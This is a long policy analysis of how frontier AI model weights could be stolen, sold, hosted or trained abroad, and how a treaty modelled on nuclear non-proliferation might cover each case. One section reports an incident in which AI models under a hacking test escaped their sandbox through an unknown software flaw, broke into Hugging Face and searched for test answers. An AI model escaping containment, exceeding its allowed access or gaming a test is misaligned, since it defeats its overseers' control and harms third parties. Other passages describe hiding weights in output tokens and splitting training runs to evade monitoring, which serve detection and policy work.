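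A verifier can check whether a server is hiding weights in its output tokens by rerunning a sample of requests on a trusted machine with the same random numbers. The tokens should match except for a few differences caused by rounding on different chips. There will be more differences if the server has been choosing tokens to encode weights.

The verifier has to keep checking for months, and an ordinary statistical test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) draws on a branch of statistics that deals with this problem. The method resembles betting. Suppose 1 per cent of an honest server's tokens fail to match, and a thief's choices would raise this to 5 per cent. The verifier starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5 after each mismatch, and by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 after each match. On an honest server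 the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier continues. On the thief's server the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.041 per token, so it typically reaches 1,000 after

ln(1,000) / 0.041 ≈ 170 tokens

A careful thief could tamper with fewer tokens and stay hidden for longer, but would get less data out. The check covers only the answers, so it would miss data sent out over another connection.

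### Logs and decoys

Access logs record who accessed the weights and when. RAND's SL2 requires a log that staff can add to but not edit, and SL4 requires hardware that protects the log by letting data flow in only one direction. At SL3, no more than 20 people can make a full copy, and each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. An inspector could compare the approvals with the log and ask about any copy that was not approved. However, an intruder who gets around the approved software may leave no entry in the log.

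An owner can also plant a decoy, such as a fake weights file on a poorly protected server. Any access to the decoy sets off an alarm, and few alarms will be false because employees have no reason to open it. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but reports that many experts think they do not work. Decoys seem more likely to catch an outsider searching an unfamiliar network than an insider who knows where the real file is.

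### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They did not steal a frontier model, but unusually exact dates show how long it took to notice the intrusion and identify its source.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access and could only install software through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13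 July.

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had contained the intruder but did not know which model was behind the attack. Co-founder Clement Delangue later said that the skill involved had made the company suspect a frontier laboratory (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, twelve days after the intruder's first recorded action.

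Those actions spanned about 108 hours. In that time, an intruder could send nearly five copies of a one-terabyte model at 100 megabits a second, but only about 5 per cent of one copy at 1 megabit a second. Even fairly quick detection would therefore come too late on a fast line, while a slow line would give the defenders time to act.

A state would probably be harder to catch. The OpenAI models had no reason to go slowly and acted thousands of times in a few days, whereas RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The theft would also be harder to attribute, because OpenAI found the unusual activity on its own systems and admitted it, but a government that had stolen a model would presumably deny it.

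The escape also supports RAND's preference for limits built into hardware. OpenAI's barrier depended on software, and its models found a flaw in it. OpenAI has since tightened its infrastructure controls, although this slows its research, and has deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

### Noticing a stolen copy in use

If the owner misses the theft, another government might still learn of the copy through spies or from someone who works with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note strong precedents for both. They are less hopeful about finding secret data centres and would rather track the chips. Tracking chips helps against large-scale use, but a state could run a stolen model on a server or two that it owned for another purpose.

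Unexplained capability is another clue to theft. If a state with 2,000 known chips began offering a model that would have taken 50,000 to train, it might have stolen the weights. It might also have distilled the model from another one, rented foreign chips or improved an open-weight model. Provenance tests could help investigators decide between these explanations if they could query the model, but that would be difficult if the state kept it for secret military work.

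### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

No theft of a leading developer's closed weights appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found none a year earlier. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and perhaps a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, so that leak was more like a recipient breaking a licence than a break-in.

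The press also uses the word "stolen" for distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an American accusation that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) applies the word to a model's written reasoning, which a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move between models. Neither case involves copying the weights, so a treaty that banned only "theft of models" would invite a dispute about whether it covered such cases.

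The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### States that steal or receive stolen copies

If a restricted state's intelligence service copies a frontier model, the state has acquired that model. Under the UN International Law Commission's general rules of 2001, a state is responsible for what its agencies do. The treaty would still be needed, because governments disagree about whether espionage by itself breaks international law.

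It is harder to hold a state responsible for theft by private hackers. Under the same rules, a state answers for their conduct if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct. Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had armed and financed the Nicaraguan contras, but did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States because it found insufficient proof that the United States had effective control of the operations concerned.

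A ban on receipt largely avoids the need to prove who ordered the theft. If the hackers hand the model to a ministry, the accuser needs to show only that the ministry received it. Shaker reads "any transferor" in the nuclear treaty as including private persons, and on that reading the phrase would cover such a gift. If the hackers post the weights online and the ministry downloads them, it is less clear that anyone transferred them to the state, so "otherwise acquire" is the safer basis for an accusation.

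If the hackers keep the model for themselves, the state has not acquired it, so the treaty would have to oblige the state to stop people on its territory from holding such a model. A ministry might also buy software without knowing that it contains stolen weights. It would be harsh to treat the purchase itself as a breach, but reasonable to treat it as one if the ministry kept using the model after learning where it came from.

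The same rule would also work for an AI agent that stole a model without being told to. Schneier asks why OpenAI has not been charged under American computer-crime law, and says that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis. A treaty could avoid much of the argument about intent by requiring the state to report and delete any stolen copy as soon as it found out.

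If a state steals only part of a model's weights, it is unclear how much it must take to have acquired the model. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of the weights would be useful, though it says this may change, and thinks that 25 per cent might be enough. A ban on attempts would make the exact figure less important. It would also cover a state that broke into a laboratory but got nothing, and so had not acquired a model in any ordinary sense.

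### A supplier's duty to guard its weights

On Shaker's reading, a nuclear-weapon state can break the treaty by guarding its warheads badly. By the same reasoning, a supplier state would have to make its companies protect their weights. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) is a precedent, since it requires every state to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treat the protection of weights as part of non-proliferation, although their main concern is terrorists and other rogue actors.

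The case for a duty to guard is stronger for AI than for warheads, because a supplier that staged the theft of a model would still have the model, while a government that staged the theft of a warhead to arm an ally would lose the warhead. Without this duty, suppliers could easily evade a ban on transfer by staging thefts, which outsiders would struggle to tell from real ones.

However, an absolute duty to prevent theft would go too far. If SL5 is still out of reach, even a careful supplier could lose its weights to a determined major power. The supplier would then have violated its duty and would have a strong reason to hide the theft. A better rule would require a set level of protection, such as SL4, open to outside inspection. It would punish a supplier for falling below that level or hiding an intrusion, but not for the theft itself. The rule should also require suppliers to report an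 intrusion within a few days of noticing it. That deadline seems realistic, since Hugging Face published its first account three days after the last recorded action, before it knew who was responsible.

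## Purchase, licence and hosted access

A restricted state can get a model from a willing supplier instead of stealing one. The supplier can transfer the weights permanently, keep them and answer the state's requests through an API, or use one of several arrangements in between. These arrangements differ in who can copy the model, alter it by further training, redirect it to a new use or user, and switch it off.

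| Form of supply | Who can copy | Who can alter | Who can redirect | Who can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or gift of weights | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Takeover of the company | New owner | New owner | New owner | New owner |
| Licensed copy run by the buyer | Buyer, by breaking the licence | Buyer, by breaking the licence | Buyer | Buyer, and the supplier if the copy needs renewed keys |
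| Copy in a sealed facility in the buyer's country | Supplier | Supplier | Buyer, within the supplier's limits | Either |
| Ordinary API use | Supplier | Supplier | Customer, within the supplier's limits | Supplier |

A buyer who gets the weights outright can do anything with them that the developer can. The developer keeps its own copy, so it could sell the same model to ten governments, and each of them could pass it on. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that free public release gives the weights to everyone, and the developer then loses control of them.

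Under a licence, the buyer runs the model on its own machines and promises not to copy or alter it. In 2025, for example, Google began offering its Gemini models on servers that customers keep on site, some with no outside connection, and named Singaporean government agencies among the users. A supplier cannot send a shutdown signal to a disconnected machine, but it can encrypt the weights and issue keys that expire, so the model stops working unless the supplier renews the keys.

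A sealed facility stands in the buyer's country, but the supplier's staff run the machines and hold the keys. The buyer sends requests and gets answers, much like an API customer, but its data stays in the country. The buyer can also cut the power or send in the police.

Companies sell both arrangements as "sovereign" AI. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as an organisation's ability to control its own infrastructure, data, models and policies. Buyers can have very different degrees of that control, so a treaty that allowed or banned "sovereign" deployments would do little to specify how much control a buyer may have.

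An API customer has the least control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5.21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it at once, but one with the weights on its own servers could have kept using it.

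### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Nuclear diplomats have argued for decades about a similar arrangement, in which one country keeps control of a weapon based in another. According to Hood, the United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Americans keep custody of them in peacetime, but the hosts' forces train to use them, and NATO policy would allow them to do so in a war. Every NATO member except France also takes part in nuclear planning.

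Russia made a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023. President Putin announced it in March, Russian personnel began training Belarusians in April, and by late December President Lukashenko said the deliveries were complete. Putin argued that the United States had been doing the same for decades, although in 2015 Russia had called NATO's arrangement a "blatant violation" of Articles I and II, and objected again in 2022.

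Each side can cite one of the two dictionary senses of "transfer". Stationing a warhead abroad is a transfer if moving it is enough, but not if the owner must also give up possession or control. "Control" is just as uncertain, since it can mean having power over something or merely having a "restraining or directing influence" over it. An ally that helps write the war plans has some influence over the weapons, but it shares that influence with others and cannot fire them alone.

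The drafting record does not settle the matter. Even the strict Soviet proposals did not rule out stationing under the owner's command, while Burma, India and others wanted to close every gap.

The United States later explained its permissive reading to its allies, the Soviet Union and some other delegations. Hood objects that such an explanation counts only if all the negotiating states shared the understanding. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position. The United States published its reading eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed.

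Later practice is mixed too. In 1975 the treaty's first review conference declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, while both superpowers openly kept weapons on allied soil. That favours the permissive reading, but Yugoslavia recorded its dissent, and other states have objected at many conferences since.

Hood concludes that the text, the drafting record and later practice leave stationing, training and joint planning unsettled, but that a transfer in wartime is barred. For the wartime bar, Hood relies on the withdrawal clause and on the 1985 review conference, which agreed that the two articles serve to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances".

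This seems legally right, but in practice the ambiguity has helped the states that already had weapons abroad, since nobody could prove them wrong. An equally vague AI treaty would help suppliers that already had copies abroad when it came into force.

### The same words applied to a model

Suppose an American company puts a copy of a frontier model in a data centre in a restricted state. Whether this breaks a ban worded like the nuclear treaty depends on who runs the copy and how the parties interpret the ban's terms.

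| Arrangement | "Transfer" as moving the thing | "Transfer" as handing over possession or control | "Control" as full power | "Control" as some influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy run by the buyer | Breach | Breach | Breach, unless the supplier can switch it off | Breach |
| Copy in a sealed facility | Breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| API use from abroad | No breach | No breach | No breach | Arguably a breach |

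Both meanings of "transfer" cover the licensed copy, because the file has moved and the buyer now possesses it. Only one of them covers the sealed copy, which is the closest equivalent of a stationed warhead.

Unlike a stationed warhead, which the host cannot use unless there is a war, a model in a sealed facility can write software and analyse intelligence for the host all day. A ban on possession alone would therefore let a restricted state get most of the benefits of a frontier model. Adopting the broad meaning of "control" would make the ban too wide. An API customer directs the model with every request, so almost every country would be in breach.

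A drafter would do better to name the powers over a model that a restricted state may not have. The power to copy it matters most, because a supplier can switch off a model in a sealed facility but cannot recall copies that have left the facility. The power to alter it comes next, since further training can remove a model's safeguards.

A supply contract might promise to give the host the keys in an emergency such as war, much as NATO plans to release warheads to its allies. On Hood's reading of the nuclear treaty, handing over the keys would be a breach even in wartime, but it would remain disputed whether the earlier promise and the training of the host's engineers were also breaches. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by banning the promise as well.

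The host might also seize the building. If the supplier kept the keys abroad and the machines erased their memory when tampered with, the host would get the model only as an encrypted file. It would still get the chips, which it could use to run another model.

### Buying the company

After a takeover, the weights can stay in a data centre in California while the new owner, in a restricted state, decides who uses them. This counts as a transfer only if the term covers handing over control as well as moving the weights. The new owner also gets the code, the research notes and perhaps the staff, so unlike a thief with only the weights, it learns how to build the next model.

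Governments can block such purchases. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, and the president can forbid them. In 2018 President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm.

A buyer can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American developer, and paid for a licence to its models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger, but allowed it. An authority that looked only at share purchases would have missed the deal.

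Ownership can also be hard to trace. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, classifies customers by where their ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Another of the bureau's rules extends its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

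Checking a developer's parent company would miss some cases. A restricted state's investment fund might own a fifth of a developer, with a board seat and a right to inspect its technology. The developer's parent would not have changed, but the fund might be able to get the weights. Treaty rules should therefore depend on the access a stake brings as well as its size.

### Export law and closed weights

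For a time, American law controlled the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, required a licence to send them to anyone in any country. The bureau saw a risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied state. But it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it wanted strict security wherever they did so.

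The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau would presume against granting a licence, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The control had large exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open ones. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes another exemption, subject to conditions, for weights sent to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries.

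A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The example model described earlier took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would have needed a licence. If the computation needed for the same performance halves every eight months, a developer could train an equally good model eight months later with

1.2 × 10²⁶ / 2 = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

and export it without one.

The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still in the code of regulations. The law firm Pillsbury considered it still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The formal repeal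 came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed the list entry for model weights.

The June order to Anthropic went further than the 2025 rule in treating access to a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" from the order for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the whole requirement, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

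The order's legal basis was weak. Since 2009 the bureau had repeatedly advised that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has not received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer who sends a request never sees the weights, whereas direct access to them probably would count as a release of technology. The government might reply that customers can use a model's answers to train a rival. The essay responds that an engineer can also, with much work, recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

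According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the November rule narrows the old advice for customers who rent large amounts of computing power but does not overturn it. In early December 2026, therefore, no entry on the American control list named closed weights, and ordinary API use was generally not an export. The department could still try to stop a particular company by letter, as it had in June.

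If the United States promised in a treaty not to transfer frontier models, it would need a firmer law than this, and that law might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

### Detecting a willing transfer

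Export licences are the most obvious record of a supply deal, but they show only what a company has asked permission to send. Other governments do not normally see them, and a supplier state that wants to arm an ally can approve the transfer in secret. Exemptions leave even less evidence. For example, under the 2025 rule, many allied companies could have received weights without an individual licence.

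Merger filings reveal large purchases of companies in countries that screen them. They are less likely to reveal a small stake with generous access rights, a deal to license a model and hire its makers, or a takeover in a country without screening.

Investigators can also follow payments. A restricted state that spent a billion dollars on a model would leave traces in bank records and company accounts. But the buyer and seller could hide the price in a contract for weapons or data centres, or the buyer could offer something other than money, such as military bases or cheap gas.

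On end-use visits, officials from the exporting country check how a buyer is using what it received. In a sealed facility, they could count the servers, compare serial numbers and look for broken seals. They would not find a second copy of the model on a drive in another building. The host could also delay or refuse the visit.

Cryptographic proof can supplement these visits. Manufacturers install a secret signing key in some AI chips. The supplier sends such a chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. If the signature and fingerprint are correct, the supplier's server releases the key that decrypts the weights. Anyone who copies only the encrypted file cannot use it.

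The signature identifies the chip but not its location. The supplier can limit the possible locations by timing the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if an answer arrives 4 milliseconds after the question, the chip's distance from the supplier's server is at most

200,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 400 kilometres

A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer unless the key has left the chip.

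That condition may not hold. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from an Intel server. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but a buyer that keeps the server in its own building has that access for years. Checking the chip also works only for copies that the supplier has chosen to protect. If the supplier gives away an unencrypted file, there is no particular chip to check.

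Secret gifts between allies are the hardest transfers to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret sale between companies has an independent chance of 0.2 of showing up in export records, 0.2 in payments, 0.1 in visits and 0.1 through an informer. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48

If one government gives another the same file on a drive, with no licence, payment or registered site to inspect, only an informer can reveal the transfer, and the chance of detection falls to 0.1. That is below the minimum of 0.25 needed for deterrence in the earlier example of a state that keeps its copy after being caught.

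A gift is harder to detect than a theft because no victim has a reason to investigate and complain. Both governments want to keep the transfer secret, and the giver still has its model. Limits on outgoing data do not help, because the giver's government can order the company to lift them.

Inspectors would have a better chance at the supplier's end, where they could watch outgoing data and compare the register of copies with the access logs. The nuclear treaty offers no model for this because it leaves the arsenals uninspected. Inspectors would also have to arrive before training finished, because otherwise the supplier could make an unregistered copy before they came and give it away.

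## Training a model on foreign soil

On 24 September 1965, the Soviet Union proposed that non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons "in their own territory or in the territory of other States". The final treaty does not mention where the weapons are made.

The Soviet wording would have closed a gap in West Germany's 1954 promise not to manufacture atomic weapons "in its territory", which did not rule out making them elsewhere. In 1957 the French, West German and Italian defence ministers began talks about developing nuclear weapons together. West Germany could have funded a bomb built in France without breaking the wording of its promise. Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he returned to power in 1958.

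"Manufacture" in Article II probably covers offshore work anyway. The ban binds the state wherever it acts, so a government that builds a bomb in a neighbour's laboratory has still manufactured one. The negotiators had the Soviet wording in front of them and left it out. That is weak evidence that they meant to allow offshore work, since they rewrote the whole article and the General Assembly had asked for a treaty without loop-holes. Shaker treats that request as the principle behind Articles I and II.

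Later negotiators stated where the ban applies instead of relying on the shorter text. In the Treaty of Rarotonga (1985), which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, the parties promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive "anywhere inside or outside" the zone. Explicit wording matters more for AI, because a state can train a model abroad without sending anyone there.

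### Renting, owning and commissioning

The simplest way to train a model abroad is to rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over a network. The customer uploads training data and a program, runs the program for several weeks, and downloads the weights. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

The files are a manageable size. At 4 bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up 80 terabytes. A line carrying 1 gigabit a second could send them in about a week and return the finished one-terabyte model in just over two hours.

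A state or company can also own the data centre through a foreign subsidiary. It then controls the building and staff and can decide what records to keep. But it has to buy the chips, which may need an export licence, and the host country can seize them.

A customer can also pay a foreign developer to train a model to order. This is similar to buying an existing model, except that the model does not exist when the parties sign the contract. The customer might supply the data and methods while the developer runs the machines, or it might supply only money. If the developer does all the work, the developer manufactures the model and the customer acquires it on delivery.

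### Companies that have trained abroad

Chinese companies have openly trained models abroad because American export controls kept them from importing the best chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It had previously rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, but this time it used a newly registered Malaysian company with local directors.

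In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company owned the chips.

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sending them there would be smuggling, a different offence from training abroad. Sales records would look the same in both cases, but an inspector could tell them apart by counting the chips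 in the data centre.

All these companies are private, and none of the reports shows that a government ordered the training, but the reports do show that offshore training works on a commercial scale.

### American law on remote access

Until November 2026, American law controlled the export of chips but generally not their remote use. The Commerce Department's export bureau advised in 2009 that supplying cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and took the same view in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. In May 2025 the bureau warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover most commercial training.

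The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. It aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre cannot buy chips for local customers and then freely hand them over to Chinese ones.

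"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

threshold = 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. Data centres that already served customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of those earlier deals are open to challenge, so litigation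 seems likely.

The rule works through the supply of American technology, so a data centre built entirely with Chinese chips and technology would probably escape it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has no direct power over foreign governments that tolerate evasion. It can only threaten them, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export system as possible consequences.

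Congress has worked on the same problem more slowly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clear authority over remote use, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. On 26 June two members introduced the Cloud Security Act. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the act would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. Because reporting would be voluntary, a provider that earns millions from a customer would have little reason to do it.

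In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report when those customers trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. It does not appear to have issued a final rule. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, but only to find out whether they come from the listed countries.

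### Who breaks the promise

If a ministry of a restricted state trains a frontier model on chips rented abroad, the state has made a frontier model. It should not matter whether the ministry downloads the weights. If it can copy and alter them whenever it likes, it has the most important powers over the model even while the weights stay in the foreign data centre.

A private company's training run is harder to attribute to its home state. As with theft by private hackers, the run is attributable only if the state directed, controlled or adopted it, and none of the published cases meets that test. The treaty would therefore have to require each restricted state to stop its companies from training frontier models anywhere, including through foreign subsidiaries.

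The host may also be in breach, depending on which promise it has made. If it is a supplier, an AI version of Article I would forbid it to help by providing the chips. But if it is itself a restricted state, the nuclear wording has a gap, because Article II bars non-nuclear states from receiving help with manufacture but not from giving it.

General international law fills that gap but leaves another for suppliers. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state that knowingly helps another to break an obligation shares responsibility if the same act would also be wrongful for the helper. This covers a restricted host, which has also promised not to train frontier models, but not a supplier, which may train as many as it likes. Without a clause like Article I, a supplier could host the whole project and argue that it had done nothing wrong.

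The Treaty of Rarotonga has a simpler rule on assistance, which forbids its parties to help *any* state make a nuclear explosive. An AI treaty could apply the same duty to every host. But a host that does not know who its customers are can plead ignorance, so the duty would have little effect unless hosts also had to identify their customers.

A host country outside the treaty is not bound by it. The restricted state would still be in breach by training a model there, and the other parties could pressure the host by withholding chips, which is roughly how the American rule works.

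### MIRI's limits on training

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, makes each party responsible for its whole jurisdiction. A host country is therefore responsible for a training run on its soil even if a foreigner pays for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft relies mainly on a limit on new training runs, but it also contains a general prohibition and a separate limit on further training of existing models.

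| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The draft also bars anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because improving methods get more out of the same computation each year. They estimate that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so both would have been illegal. The example frontier model in this account took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 times the limit.

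An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent use, 1,000 of them reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A data centre with 760 chips, just under the American threshold, would reach MIRI's limit in about 38 days. In a year it could do 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times that limit, without needing a licence under the remote-access rule. It would need more than 12 years to train the example frontier model. The American threshold therefore does little to stop the training of models of DeepSeek-R1's size, but it does block a single rented site from training at the frontier.

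The cluster limit is much tighter. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

### Splitting the job

A state that wants to avoid attention can divide one training run among several hosts. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. Every few hours the sites send one another the changes in their weights, average them, and continue from the result. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method of this kind in which the sites exchange updates only about once every 500 steps.

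Training a model with 30 billion weights on about 5.8 trillion tokens takes 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight per token, which 1,000 H100s can do in 30 days. At 2 bytes per weight, a full set of weight changes is 60 gigabytes and takes eight minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. If the sites exchange changes every six hours, they lose only about 2 per cent of their time. The model probably loses some quality too, and more as the number of sites grows.

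If four hosts supply 250 chips each, each host sees a run of 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer instead rents 125 servers with eight chips each, each server performs about 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows how four rules apply to what each host can see on its own.

| Rule | One host, 1,000 chips | Four hosts, 250 chips each | 125 servers, 8 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Caught | Missed | Missed |
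| American threshold, about 760 H100s | Caught | Missed, unless the sites count as linked | Missed, unless the sites count as linked |
| Approve runs above 10²² FLOP | Caught | Noticed, but each part looks lawful | Missed |
| Monitor sites with more than 16 H100s | Caught | Site monitored | Site monitored, if it is an ordinary data centre |

Under MIRI's draft, a training run above the limit is illegal even if a state divides it among several foreign hosts, because the limit applies to the total computation used in training. But each host sees only its own part, and may truthfully report that it has hosted nothing above the limit.

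The American rule tries to deal with this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halves of one company's cloud would probably qualify, but data centers run by four unrelated companies might not, even if a customer exchanges files between them and uses them as one machine.

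MIRI's cluster rule is the hardest to avoid because it is based on the number of chips in a place, whoever is using them. A customer who rents a single server in a large data centre is still using a monitored facility. To escape monitoring altogether, the state would need at least 63 separate premises with no more than 16 chips each.

Splitting a training run across data centres is much less practical at the frontier. A data centre that stays below the American threshold contributes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so the example frontier model would need about 51 of them. Organising that in secret would be a large undertaking, though the number falls as training methods improve.

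### What the host can see

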